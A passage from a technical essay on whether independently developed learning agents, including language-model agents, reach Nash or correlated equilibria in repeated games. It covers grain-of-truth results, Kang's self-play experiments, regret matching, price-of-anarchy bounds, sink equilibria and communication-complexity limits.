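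The scraper may be learning throughout. The blocker needs to have considered the scraper's whole way of responding to events, including how it learns, and that can stay the same even as the scraper's behaviour changes.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives an example with the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets ¾ if both cooperate and ¼ if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. Suppose each player believes the other will cooperate until some round (possibly forever) or until the first defection, and will defect from then on. A best reply to any such belief is itself a strategy of this kind, so the beliefs contain a grain of truth. The players then either cooperate forever or both defect from some round on. Play settles in both cases, but mutual cooperation is worth three times as much as mutual defection in the long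 run, and the theorem alone does not determine which will happen.

Leike notes that the example loses its grain of truth if the players also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. A best reply may then be to defect once and then try to restore cooperation, and none of the strategies they have considered does that.

### Where the grain of truth comes from

John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that this difficulty is widespread. The strategies that a player can learn to predict often don't overlap with the strategies that are best replies to what players have learned. To see why, suppose that each agent in the website game uses a non-random strategy that the other can learn to predict. Eventually each would know the other's next move. The blocker would then always catch the scraper and the scraper would always get away, which is impossible.

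In 2001, Foster and Young reached an even more discouraging result for players who are unsure of each other's payoffs, as agents from separate developers would be. In some very simple games, rational players almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately, or come close to a Nash equilibrium. One such game is the website game with a small random amount added to each payoff before play begins.

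If the agents care only about the current round, the random amounts make exact indifference vanishingly unlikely, so each agent picks a definite entrance every round and one of them loses. Suppose the scraper loses at A. It chose A because it thought the blocker was at least about as likely to be at B, but the blocker was certain to be at A. The same reasoning applies when the blocker loses, so in every round one agent's forecast is off by about a half or more.

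Suitable beliefs can exist despite these results. If two players are already in equilibrium and each is certain of the other's strategy, their beliefs trivially contain a grain of truth. It is harder to find beliefs that are broad enough for the players to count as learning and that still include the players' own best replies. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, found a very large set of strategies that meets both requirements. It includes every strategy a computer can carry out, as well as the best replies to all reasonable beliefs about the set. When the repeated game is known, Bayesian players with such beliefs come to play an approximate equilibrium.

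Their construction relies on a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers whether a program will produce a given output with more than a given probability. The program may itself consult the oracle. Leike describes a program that queries the oracle about which of its two outputs is more likely, then produces the other. Either definite answer would be wrong, so the oracle picks between them at random with equal probability, which makes both outputs equally likely. The scraper and the blocker need something very close to this to hold consistent beliefs about each other.

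The solution relies on an oracle that no program can compute exactly. A program can produce ever better approximations, but no one can know how good the current one is. More importantly for separate developers, all the players have to use the same oracle. It picks one consistent set of beliefs that everyone knows about, which is a form of coordination. Hart and Mas-Colell's informal Coordination Conservation Law suggests that something like this would be needed.

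Thomas Norman proposed a different repair in 2022. According to *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026), Norman's insight was that players have to predict and respond well only along the path that play actually takes, not in situations that never arise. This avoids Nachbar's conflict except in what Norman calls MM\* games.

A game is MM\* if every player would get less than its floor by openly committing to any single action while the others respond in their own interest. A player's floor is the lowest payoff that the others can impose on it when it knows their mix of actions and responds as well as possible. In the website game, an agent that commits to an entrance gets 0, while its floor is ½. Rock-paper-scissors is MM\* for the same reason.

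Norman's repair also leaves out Jordan's ring, the game that Hart and Mas-Colell used in 2003. If player 1 commits to an action, player 3 chooses the other one. Player 2 wants to differ from player 3, so player 2 matches player 1, and player 1 gets 0.

Kang describes the exclusion as covering games without a pure equilibrium, but the definition is somewhat narrower. For example, a worker might net 2 by working, 3 by shirking unobserved and 0 if an inspector catches them shirking. The inspector wants to inspect only if the worker shirks, so the game has no pure equilibrium. Yet the game is not MM\*, because the worker gets 2 by committing to work, and even constant inspection can't lower the worker's payoff below 2.

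### Language models as Bayesian players

Kang applies Norman's approach to language-model agents. A language model's predictions may behave roughly like Bayesian updating on the transcript, though whether deployed models learn this way is an empirical question. The model's choices are harder to fit into the theory, because it samples its output and does not reliably pick the best action. Kang therefore assumes a weaker procedure, posterior-sampling best response. The agent draws one hypothesis about the opponent's strategy at random, in proportion to how strongly it believes each one, and plays a best reply to it.

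If $p(g)$ is the agent's current belief in hypothesis $g$, the loss from acting on a single draw is at most

$$D = 1 - \sum_g p(g)^2,$$

which is the chance that two independent draws would differ. When payoffs run from 0 to 1 and the agent is 90% sure of one hypothesis and gives the rest to another, it loses at most 0.18. The loss disappears as the agent becomes certain. Kang also shows that lingering uncertainty does no harm between hypotheses that call for the same response.

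Under Kang's assumptions, almost every course of play reaches a time after which the agents stay close to some approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the repeated game. The theorem does not limit how long this takes or determine which equilibrium they approach. In some equilibria, the agents keep changing their actions, for example by taking turns.

Kang's assumptions are demanding. Besides excluding MM\* games, Kang assumes that all agents see all actions and that each agent carries out its chosen plan. Each agent considers a finite set of hypotheses that must include the opponent's actual strategy, and the evidence must eventually rule out any hypothesis that would call for a different response. An extension covers agents that see only noisy private payoffs, but each agent must then also consider a finite set of possible payoff tables that includes the true one.

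The assumption about the menu is the hardest to accept. If the opponent uses the same procedure, its actual strategy is to draw hypotheses from its own menu and respond to them. That is much more complicated than tit-for-tat or permanent retaliation, so a menu of simple strategies does not contain it. A menu that did contain it would have to describe an opponent whose own menu describes the first agent, and so on, which is the original grain-of-truth problem. Norman's repair reduces what agents have to get right, but it does not provide a menu that contains the opponent's actual strategy.

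### Five games between copies

Kang tested the theory on Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model. Two fresh copies played each other in the prisoner's dilemma and four other games. In the battle of the sexes, the players want to coordinate but prefer different options. In the promotion game, two firms choose between regular prices, discounts and a price war. The Samaritan game pairs a helper with a recipient who may work or shirk. In the lemons game, a seller chooses quality and a buyer decides whether to buy.

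Each match lasted at least 200 rounds and then continued with probability 0.75 after every round, so the agents never knew which round would be last. Kang ran 20 matches per condition and scored rounds 190 to 200. The agents saw each other's past actions but had no other way to communicate.

The experiment compared three procedures. The first asked the model directly for an action, with its built-in reasoning switched off. The second asked it to predict the opponent's next move and then respond, a method for which Kang proves convergence only to stage-game equilibria. The third was posterior sampling. The table gives the range of average scores across the five games.

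| Payoffs and measure | Direct answer | Predict, then act | Posterior sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known payoffs, any equilibrium action | 0% in lemons, 100% elsewhere | 100% | 100% |
| Known payoffs, prompted cooperative path | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
| Private noisy payoffs, any equilibrium action | 69.1–100% | 60–100% | 90.5–100% |
| Private noisy payoffs, prompted cooperative path | 0–10% | 0–15% | 72.7–79.1% |

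The scores for "any equilibrium action" are less impressive than they look, because the measure counts any equilibrium of the stage game and any step on a chosen cooperative path. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, mutual defection and mutual cooperation both count. In four of the five games, half of all possible outcomes count, so agents choosing at random would score about 50%. Scores near 100% show that the copies had settled into some compatible pattern, but not that they understood what kept it stable.

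The cooperative path is a much stricter test, and posterior sampling clearly did better on it than the other methods. However, the prompt described a particular cooperative strategy and told each agent to expect its opponent to follow it. Kang acknowledges this and presents the experiment as a test of whether agents can carry out such a strategy once they have favourable beliefs. The experiment does not show whether they would arrive at compatible beliefs without help.

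The successful agents were also hardly off-the-shelf. The model chose a label for the opponent's strategy from a short menu, and separate software then simulated candidate strategies against that label and selected the one with the highest payoff. Kang had designed the menus so that observed play would rule out wrong labels. The results show that a model with this menu and software can sustain cooperation for 200 rounds, but not how the same model would play if a company simply deployed it with its ordinary reasoning switched on.

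The biggest gap is between Kang's experiments and the conclusion drawn from them. Kang argues that agents from different developers can reach stable outcomes without all going through the same fine-tuning, which would be impractical to require of competitors. But the two agents in the experiments had the same weights, instructions and set of strategies, and in the cooperative condition they also received the same suggestion about what to expect. Copies that share all this are unusually likely to hold compatible beliefs, which agents from competing developers would have to arrive at separately.

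Kang's theorem allows the agents to differ if each one's menu contains the other's strategy. Self-play, in which an agent meets copies of itself, is a poor test of that condition. A better test would be cross-play between agents from separate training runs, using menus and prompts that different teams wrote without consulting each other. It would also need to include games with no pure equilibrium, like the one with the scraper and the blocker, since all five of Kang's games have one.

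## The case that Nash equilibrium is the wrong standard

The warning about instability and the doubts discussed so far both rest on the assumption that agents should reach a Nash equilibrium. Some researchers reject that assumption. If they are right, the theorems show only that learners fail to reach an outcome they didn't need to reach. These researchers disagree about what should replace Nash equilibrium as the standard, and each of their proposals has its own problems.

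### Asking for less

Suppose two companies' shopping agents collect prices from the same small website, and each can send its requests slowly or fast. If both go fast, the site crashes and neither gets anything. Game theorists call this game Chicken. In each pair of payoffs, Agent 1's comes first.

| | Agent 2 slow | Agent 2 fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 slow** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Agent 1 fast** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

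The game has three Nash equilibria. In two, one agent goes fast and the other slowly. In the third, each agent goes slowly with probability 2/3, so they average a payoff of about 4.67 each and crash the site in one round out of nine.

Now suppose a mediator picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: both agents go slowly, only agent 1 goes fast, or only agent 2 goes fast. The mediator tells each agent only its own part. An agent told to go fast knows that the other will go slowly, so it gets 7 by obeying and would get 6 by disobeying. An agent told to go slowly thinks the other is equally likely to go fast or slowly, so it gets 4 on average by obeying and would get 3.5 by going fast. Both agents therefore obey, average 5 each, and never crash the site.

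A correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, is a joint distribution of play in which no agent gains by departing from the action recommended to it. The one with the highest total payoff here recommends with probability 1/2 that both agents go slowly, and it gives each agent 5.25.

A coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker version of a correlated equilibrium, in which nobody gains by committing to one fixed action before seeing the recommendation. The two are the same in Chicken, because an agent that commits to going fast changes only the rounds in which the mediator would have told it to go slowly, which amounts to disobeying that one recommendation. With more than two actions, they can differ a great deal.

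### Regret matching

Agents from competing companies usually have no mediator. In 2000, Hart and Mas-Colell showed that a shared record of past play can do the same job. Their rule, called regret matching, is uncoupled, because an agent needs to know only its own payoffs and what everybody did. After each round, the agent does the following:

1. It takes the action it has just played, say slow, and finds every past round in which it played that action.
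2. It works out how much more it would have earned in those rounds by going fast, holding the other agent's actions fixed.
3. It divides this total by the number of rounds played so far, and counts a negative result as zero.
4. It switches to fast with a probability proportional to the result. Otherwise it goes slowly again.

Suppose agent 1 went slowly in six of the first ten rounds, and agent 2 went slowly in five of those six. If agent 1 had gone fast in those six rounds instead, its payoff would have been 1 higher in each of the five rounds when agent 2 went slowly and 2 lower in the round when agent 2 went fast. That is a net gain of 3, or 0.3 per round over the ten rounds. The rule divides this average by a constant to get the probability that agent 1 switches, and the constant is large enough to keep switching rare. If the constant is 15, the probability is 0.02.

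The reason this works is easiest to see for an agent that chooses its probabilities directly. Let $R_{SF}$ be the total the agent would have gained by replacing slow with fast whenever it went slowly, and let $R_{FS}$ be the total for the opposite replacement, with negative totals again counting as zero. Suppose the agent goes slowly with the probability $p$ that balances the two:

$$p\,R_{SF} = (1-p)\,R_{FS}.$$

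Let $g$ be the advantage of fast over slow in the coming round, which depends on what the other agent does. On average, $R_{SF}$ changes by $pg$ and $R_{FS}$ by $-(1-p)g$. The sum of their squares therefore changes by about

$$2g\left[\,p\,R_{SF} - (1-p)\,R_{FS}\right] = 0,$$

plus a leftover of at most $g^2$, which never exceeds 4 in this game. After $T$ rounds the sum of squares is at most about $4T$, so the totals are at most about $2\sqrt{T}$. Per round that is $2/\sqrt{T}$, or 0.02 after 10,000 rounds.

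Regret matching reaches roughly this balance without calculating $p$. The agent switches away from each action at a rate proportional to its regret for having played it. These regrets, averaged per round, change more and more slowly, so over time the agent divides its rounds between the actions in about the right proportion.

These totals measure swap regret, which is how much more a player could have gained, in hindsight, by replacing each action with some other action every time it was used. If no player has swap regret, the record of joint play meets the definition of a correlated equilibrium, with the record serving as the mediator. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that when all players use regret matching, the long-run frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria in every game. This result fits their informal remark about coordination, because correlated equilibrium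 allows for coordination and the learning rule doesn't have to supply it.

Plain regret is how much better the best single fixed action would have done, in hindsight, than the player's actual choices. If every player's average regret goes to zero, the frequencies of joint play approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, describe a version of regret matching that compares the agent's whole history with each fixed action. They credit it with reaching correlated equilibria, but that comparison supports only convergence to coarse correlated equilibria.

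Low swap regret can also be hard to achieve for agents with many options, such as those that write free text. Piliouras and colleagues note that the methods whose running time doesn't grow steeply with the number of actions need a number of rounds exponential in $1/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the swap regret per round that the designer will tolerate.

### What low regret guarantees about costs

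Low regret can limit how badly a group does even if play never settles. The price of anarchy is the ratio of the total cost at the worst equilibrium to the lowest possible total cost. Its best-known application is to congestion games, in which agents choose among shared resources such as roads or servers. If each of a resource's $x$ users has a cost of $ax+b$, where $a$ and $b$ are nonnegative, the price of anarchy is at most 5/2.

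The proof is short. Suppose $x$ agents now use some resource, and $y$ agents would use it in the cheapest arrangement. An agent that moved there alone would share it with at most $x$ others. For all whole numbers,

$$y(x+1) \le \tfrac{5}{3}y^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}x^2.$$

Let $C$ be the current total cost and $C^*$ the lowest possible one. Adding the inequality up over all resources shows the following: if each agent in turn took up its part in the cheapest arrangement while the others stayed put, the costs they would face sum to at most $\tfrac53 C^* + \tfrac13 C$. At a coarse correlated equilibrium no agent gains by committing to its part, so

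$$C \le \tfrac53 C^* + \tfrac13 C, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad C \le \tfrac52 C^*.$$

The proof uses only averages, so it applies to agents that keep changing their actions forever, as long as their regret is low.

The navigation agents that overshoot from one road to the other have high regret. When about 98% of the traffic swings back and forth each day, the average driver's travel time is about 0.96, while a driver who stuck to either road would average about 0.5. Guarantees for low-regret agents therefore don't apply to these agents, and a developer could detect the problem by making this comparison with the agent's own logs.

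Piliouras and colleagues criticise the 5/2 bound on several grounds, one of which is that it permits terrible outcomes. Suppose two agents share two identical machines, and each agent's cost is the number of agents on its machine. The lowest possible total cost is 2, so the bound allows a total of 5. But the worst outcome, in which both agents always pick the same machine, has a total cost of only 4. The bound therefore excludes nothing, even though each agent could guarantee itself an expected cost of 1.5 by tossing a coin to choose its machine. This is a fair criticism of the bound but not of low regret itself, because a low-regret agent does at least as well on average as the coin toss.

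Their other criticism is more serious. The bound requires $b$ to be at least zero, and realistic costs can violate this. If a machine takes one second for the first task and two for each later one, because it has to reset in between, then the time for $x$ tasks is $2x-1$. With such costs, the ratio has no upper limit. In one of their examples, two agents each have a cost of $w+1$ if they choose the same option. If they choose different options, each has a cost of 1 in one arrangement and $w$ in the other. Both arrangements are equilibria, since an agent that switches alone raises its cost to $w+1$. With $w=100$, the cost in the worse equilibrium is a hundred times the cost in the better one.

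Adding 1,000 to every cost in this example would change nobody's behaviour but reduce the ratio from 100 to about 1.1. A ratio is meaningful when costs are in seconds or dollars, but the zero point of a reward function is often arbitrary. Developers may learn very little from a price-of-anarchy bound for agents trained on such a function.

### What low regret leaves open

Some coarse correlated equilibria consist entirely of strictly dominated choices, meaning choices that are worse than some alternative whatever the other agent does. Suppose two agents exchange files in format A or format B, and each gets 1 if the formats match and 0 if they don't. Each agent may also pay a fee of 0.2 that buys nothing, so paying it is strictly dominated. Now suppose both agents always pay the fee, and both use format A in odd rounds and format B in even rounds. Each averages 0.8. Neither has any regret,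 because committing in advance to either format without the fee would earn only 0.5, as the formats would match in just half of the rounds.

The mistake produces swap regret, because the agent would gain 0.2 each time by playing "A without the fee" instead of "A with the fee". No correlated equilibrium includes a strictly dominated action.

Game theorists already knew that coarse correlated equilibria have this defect in general. Piliouras and colleagues proved that it also occurs in congestion games of the kind that the 5/2 bound covers, and that uncoupled low-regret algorithms can converge to such an equilibrium at the fastest possible rate while every agent plays a dominated strategy in every round. However, they chose the algorithms to produce this result. Such an algorithm can follow a wasteful sequence of moves as long as the other agents do too, and switch to a sensible rule if they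 don't. Under multiplicative weights, the rule used in the road example, the option with the fee would lose weight relative to the free one in every round and soon disappear. The theorem shows that a developer can't rely on a low-regret certificate alone, but it is weak evidence that real learners behave this way.

Low swap regret doesn't make play settle either. The scraper and the blocker that circle around one half have no regret in the long run and, because they have only two actions each, no swap regret either. Piliouras and colleagues took a three-agent system known to be chaotic and coupled it to an exact copy. The six agents have two actions each and follow the replicator dynamic. If each agent starts from the same strategy as its counterpart, play is chaotic, yet total swap regret stays bounded and each agent's average strategy converges to its part in a Nash equilibrium.

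Counterparts would almost never match exactly by chance. In simulations, a tiny mismatch grew until play left the chaotic region and approached one of several simpler cycles, with the details of the mismatch determining which one. So the chaos is fragile, but where play will end up is still hard to predict. Agents can therefore meet the standard of correlated equilibrium while their day-to-day behaviour is as unsettled as the pessimists expect. Whether that is a problem depends on whether the people affected care about averages or about what happens on a given day.

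### Taking the dynamics as the prediction

In 2019, Christos Papadimitriou and Georgios Piliouras proposed a more radical change. They argued that if learning doesn't lead to Nash equilibrium, that is a defect of Nash equilibrium, and game theory should study wherever learning does lead. They suggested that the "meaning" of a game is a map from a distribution over starting strategies to the resulting distribution over attractors. An attractor is a set of states (a point, a cycle or something more complex) that nearby play approaches and does not leave. They used the replicator dynamic as the learning rule.

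Chicken shows what the map adds to a list of equilibria. Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 go slowly. The replicator dynamic is then

$$\dot x = x(1-x)(2-3y), \qquad \dot y = y(1-y)(2-3x).$$

If $x$ is smaller than $y$ at the start, agent 1 ends up always going fast and agent 2 always going slowly. If $y$ is smaller, the roles are reversed. Play reaches the mixed equilibrium only if $x$ and $y$ start exactly equal. From a uniformly random start, each of the first two outcomes therefore has a predicted probability of one half and the mixed equilibrium has a predicted probability of zero, even though all three are equally valid under Nash's definition.

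Solving the equations is impractical for larger games, and the main shortcut researchers use is the preference graph. It has a dot for every combination of definite actions. An arrow connects any two dots that differ in one player's action and points to the one that player prefers. A sink equilibrium is a set of dots that can all be reached from one another by following arrows, and that no arrow leaves. In Jordan's ring, where each of three players wants to differ from the next, the two dots at which all three choose the same action have only outgoing arrows. The other six form a single loop, because at each of them exactly one player wants to switch. That loop is the game's only sink equilibrium. With all $a_i$ equal to 1, two of the three players get 1 at every dot on the loop, so the total payoff is 2, compared with 1.5 at the Nash equilibrium.

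A computer can find all sink equilibria in time roughly proportional to the size of the payoff table. Oliver Biggar and Iman Shames showed that every attractor of the replicator dynamic contains at least one sink equilibrium. *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025) shows that the two don't always match one to one, as researchers had hoped they would, by constructing games with two sink equilibria but only one attractor. In the graph, one player moves at a time and always to a definite action, whereas learners adjust their probabilities simultaneously. From certain points inside a sink equilibrium, this lets them leave along a path that the graph doesn't show. The paper also gives a condition on the graph's arrows and payoff differences, easy to check by computer, under which the sink equilibria of a two-player game do give the attractors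 exactly.

In *Swim till You Sink*, Hakim, Milionis and colleagues (2024) computed an approximate version of the map. They added a little noise to the replicator dynamic, so that play near a definite outcome moves at random along the graph's arrows, with the chance of each move proportional to the switching agent's gain. If one agent would gain 3 by switching and another would gain 1, the first switches with probability ¾. The map then gives the probability of ending in each sink equilibrium. When play starts at a definite outcome, they proved that an algorithm can calculate these probabilities in time proportional to $|E|^{4/3}$, where $|E|$ is the number of arrows. When play starts at a mixed strategy profile, they estimated the probabilities by simulating many samples.

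We don't yet know whether a fast algorithm can do the same for the true attractors. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that one fast algorithm can list the attractors of any game, and that another can tell which attractor play approaches from a given start. Andrade and colleagues built games that imitate a computer, and no algorithm can decide whether the program in such a game halts. So if the second conjecture is true, knowing which attractor play approaches can't be enough to tell whether the program halts.

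The prediction from a replacement for Nash equilibrium is sometimes correct but nearly empty. *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph* (2022) requires that almost all play converge to the replacement and stay there, that it exist in every game, and that a computer be able to find it efficiently. The paper acknowledges that the set of all possible strategies meets all three requirements but is unenlightening. *α-Rank* (2019), which uses these ideas to rank game-playing agents, points out that the method gives exactly this set for matching pennies, which is the website game with its payoffs shifted. According to *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games* (2023), the same happens in every zero-sum game that has an equilibrium in which every action gets some probability. In the website game, Nash equilibrium at least gives the right long-run averages.

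### Whose learning rule?

The main objection to this approach is that a game's attractors depend on how the players learn. Agents choosing between two identical roads settle on an even split if they take small learning steps, but alternate between the roads if they take large ones. In the website game, the replicator dynamic circles forever, but players that can store a successful block of past play, as in Hart and Mas-Colell's 2006 construction, end up choosing each option with probability close to one half.

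Defenders of the replicator dynamic reply that it is a natural choice. It is the small-step limit of multiplicative weights, and adding a constant to an agent's payoffs doesn't change it. Some of its predictions also hold for other rules. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, compared it with best-response dynamics, in which players move straight towards their best reply to current play. They proved that a repeating sequence of definite outcomes is stable under one rule exactly when it is stable under the other, and gave a fast test for stability. They also proved that whenever a sink equilibrium is a simple loop, as in Jordan's ring, it is an attractor of the replicator dynamic whatever the exact payoffs.

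This result is encouraging, but the two rules are closely related, and neither has much in common with a language model that reads a transcript and guesses what its opponent is doing. Separate developers would also struggle to use the map, because each would need to know everyone's payoffs and how everyone's agents learn, and competitors are unlikely to disclose either. The approach suits an outside analyst with access to all the agents better than it suits any one developer.

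### Judging an agent by its partners

Shoham and his co-authors raised a more basic question. If learning doesn't converge to equilibrium, they asked, "should we be disturbed?" They thought that research on learning among several agents had mixed up five different aims, which they called agendas:

- **Computational:** using learning as a way to calculate equilibria or other properties of a game.
- **Descriptive:** finding out how people, animals or organisations actually learn.
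- **Normative:** working out which learning rules are in equilibrium with one another.
- **Prescriptive, cooperative:** designing the parts of a single system so that they adapt well to each other.
- **Prescriptive, non-cooperative:** designing one agent that earns a high reward among others.

Non-convergence matters for some of these aims and hardly at all for others. A company that deploys an agent among strangers has the last aim. Shoham and colleagues wrote that, for this aim, convergence to an equilibrium is "not a goal in and of itself".

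They also explained why low regret is a poor substitute goal. Consider this game, in which the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down is better for the row player whatever the column player does, so Up is a dominated action. But if the row player always chooses Down, an attentive column player will choose Left, and the row player gets 2. If the row player keeps choosing Up, the column player learns to choose Right, which benefits both players, and the row player gets 3. Regret is calculated as if the column player would have chosen Right anyway, so the row player's regret is 1 per round for not choosing Down. A developer who insisted on low regret would train the agent to abandon its better strategy.

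Instead, they describe a standard with three parts. The agent must do nearly as well as possible against a class of opponents that the designer names as likely. Against any other opponent, it must get at least close to the payoff it could guarantee itself. It must also do well against copies of itself. Two of the researchers had found an algorithm that meets this standard in two-player repeated games when the named opponents never change their strategy, and later work extended it to opponents that react to recent play.

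This standard depends on which class of opponents is named. Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, points out that teaching works only if the other side learns. He describes earlier work with Michael Littman in which two "bully" agents played Chicken. A bully goes fast in every round until its partner gives in, which works well against a learner, but two bullies crash the website in every round and get nothing. Each developer could have tested its agent against a thousand learners and found it excellent. The standard also counts good results against copies of the agent, which reveal little about how it will do with unfamiliar agents, as later cross-play results illustrate.

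More broadly, Stone argues that game theory is too narrow a frame for many of these problems. In simulated robot soccer, each of the 22 players makes decisions ten times a second with incomplete information. The game has equilibria in principle, but Stone saw little hope of identifying any, and he built his team by deciding which skills the players should learn separately. In systems of this size, it may be impossible to tell whether play has converged to Nash equilibrium.

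Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, agree that researchers have been too quick to adopt equilibrium, but they defend its use as a prediction. Economists mainly want to know when play will look like an equilibrium, and also what happens if it doesn't. They have less use for the normative agenda, which assumes that learning rules start in equilibrium with one another, because it doesn't explain how the rules got there.

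Fudenberg and Levine disagree with Shoham and colleagues about what rock-paper-scissors tournaments show. In the game's only equilibrium, players choose each option a third of the time, but the winners of human tournaments don't play that way. The champion of a 495-person contest in Toronto in 2005 said he read his opponents' minds. Shoham and colleagues took this as a warning against relying on equilibrium. Fudenberg and Levine reply that one should look at the whole population rather than the winner, because somebody always wins. Each player may follow a rigid pattern while the population is still in equilibrium, as long as no strategy would do better on average against the whole field. The same applies to AI agents that meet many partners once each. An observer who studies one pair may see predictable, exploitable behaviour even though the market as a whole is close to equilibrium.

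### The repeated game as the test

Fudenberg and Levine also distinguish between large populations and fixed pairs. An agent in a large anonymous population has almost no influence on how its future partners behave, so it does well to treat each round separately. When the same two agents meet every round, each can influence the other's future behavior, so the natural standard is equilibrium in the repeated game.

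This changes which outcomes count as failures. Suppose the two shopping agents both go slowly in every round and get 6 each. Either could get 7 by going fast, so this isn't a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, and each agent has a regret of 1 per round. It isn't a correlated equilibrium either, since none of those gives both agents more than 5.25. The agents fail every stage-game standard so far, but their combined payoff is higher than in any outcome that meets those standards.

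Now suppose each agent's full strategy is to go slowly until the other goes fast, and then to go fast itself forever. If one agent breaks the arrangement, it gets 7 once. After that its best choice is to go slowly against a fast partner, for 2 per round. If the game continues after each round with probability $\delta$, keeping to the arrangement is worthwhile when

$$6 \ge 7(1-\delta) + 2\delta,$$

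which holds if $\delta$ is at least 1/5. For any such $\delta$, going slowly in every round is part of a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

The folk theorem generalises this. It covers any average payoffs that the players could produce by some pattern of joint play, provided each player gets more than its floor, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to. If the players care enough about the future, some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game yields those payoffs. In the shopping game, each agent's floor is 2.

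A researcher who reports that agents failed to reach equilibrium may have tested them against the wrong game. Fudenberg and Levine make a similar point about data from real markets. If payoffs are constant, any variation in play shows that the agents are not in an equilibrium of the single-round game, but they may still be in an equilibrium of a longer game. For example, two agents that take turns going fast could be following a stable agreement.

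Under the folk theorem, nearly every pattern of play can count as an equilibrium, which makes the standard useless for prediction. Suppose agent 1 goes fast in nine rounds out of ten, agent 2 goes fast in the tenth, and the other agent goes slowly each time. They average 6.5 and 2.5, which is above both floors, so patient agents could sustain this unfair pattern as an equilibrium too. Sellers' agents could sustain high prices in the same way, and pricing experiments have looked for this.

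Whether two agents are in equilibrium also depends on behaviour that an observer may never see. Two agents that always go slowly may be ready to retaliate, or they may have learned to go slowly whatever the other does, and the logs would look the same in either case. To find out which, a tester has to make one agent go fast for a few rounds and watch how the other responds. If the other keeps going slowly, the agents are not in equilibrium even in the repeated game, and either company could gain by speeding up its own agent.

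### What Nash equilibrium still offers

If a combination of strategies is not a Nash equilibrium, at least one agent could do better by changing only its own strategy. This is true of both the stage game and the repeated game, provided the definition is applied to the game the agents are actually playing. Nash equilibrium is also relevant to learning, even though the theorems show that learners won't always reach one. Biggar and Papadimitriou recall in their 2026 paper that, under the replicator dynamic and many others, if play starts from strategies that use every action and settles on a single point, that point must be a Nash equilibrium.

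A capable agent could exploit play that meets the weaker standards. Regret compares an agent's play with fixed replacements for its actions, so it does not capture patterns in timing. Suppose the scraper's probability of using entrance A swings smoothly between 20% and 80%. The blocker that circles along with it averages ½ and has no regret, but a blocker that had worked out the timing could guard the likelier entrance in every round and average about 0.69. The scraper's developer could not have detected this danger from low regret, whereas play at the Nash equilibrium has no such pattern to exploit.

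The practical value of the weaker standards therefore depends on how well the agents forecast each other. Simple learners may cycle for years with low regret, and their developers may be satisfied with the averages. If one company then deploys an agent that can predict the cycle, the others have a reason to change, and the old averages no longer predict what will happen.

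## Sharing information and communicating

If independent agents miss equilibrium because they can't see each other's payoffs, one remedy is to let them see. In Jordan's ring, for example, player 3 could disclose $a_3$, which player 1 needs to know to find its own equilibrium probability. The 2003 theorem then no longer applies, because it covers only rules that ignore the other players' payoffs. If all three players disclose, each can compute the equilibrium $\bar x$ and follow

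$$\dot x = \bar x - x,$$

which shrinks the remaining distance like $e^{-t}$ from any starting point. Hart and Mas-Colell noted that uncoupledness has a counterpart in the design of economic mechanisms, where Leonid Hurwicz called it "privacy-preserving". Developers who adopt this remedy give up some of that privacy.

Agents can fail to reach an equilibrium even with full disclosure. A large game may be too hard to solve, as the complexity results show, and agents that do solve it may pick different solutions. The game between the two shopping agents, which crash a small website when both go fast, has three equilibria. If each agent's software picks the equilibrium in which its own agent goes fast, the site crashes in every round, although both agents have solved the game correctly. Roughgarden (2017), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, gives the example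 of two people who want to meet at an intersection in Manhattan, where every intersection is an equilibrium. A tie-breaking rule would lead agents to the same equilibrium, but the developers would have to agree on the rule in advance, and in the shopping game each would prefer one that favours its own agent.

### How much information it takes

Agents might not need to disclose everything. *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures* (Hart and Mansour, 2007) examines how many bits players must exchange to find an equilibrium when each initially knows only its own payoffs. This number also limits how fast uncoupled learning can be.

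If $n$ players have two actions each and every player sees all the actions, a round conveys at most $n$ bits. If finding the equilibrium takes $C$ bits, no uncoupled rule can find it in fewer than $C/n$ rounds. Players can also encode messages in their actions, sending at least one bit per round, so $C$ rounds are enough. The number of rounds needed therefore equals the number of bits to within a factor of $n$, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outcomes. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm pointed out this connection for two players in 2004.

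The argument holds regardless of the players' memory, computing power or motives. Hart and Mansour report similar bounds for rules that use randomness. So these bounds on speed apply even to players who can escape the 2003 theorem by using memory and random search.

Hart and Mansour's proof for mixed equilibria uses a larger version of Jordan's ring. Each player wants to match the one before it, except player 2, who wants to differ from player 1. Player 2 also gets a bonus when it and player 1 both choose action 1, and the size of the bonus depends on what the other $n-2$ players do. In equilibrium everyone except player 1 mixes evenly, and player 1 chooses action 1 with probability

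$$p_1 = \frac{1}{2-\mu},$$

where $\mu$ is the average bonus over the $2^{n-2}$ combinations of the others' actions. Each combination has a known bonus that is either on or off. Hart and Mansour chose the bonuses so that every on/off pattern gives a different average, and hence a different $p_1$. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in all these games, so it has to learn the pattern from the other players, which takes at least $2^{n-2}$ bits. With 32 players that is about a billion bits, or at least 33 million rounds.

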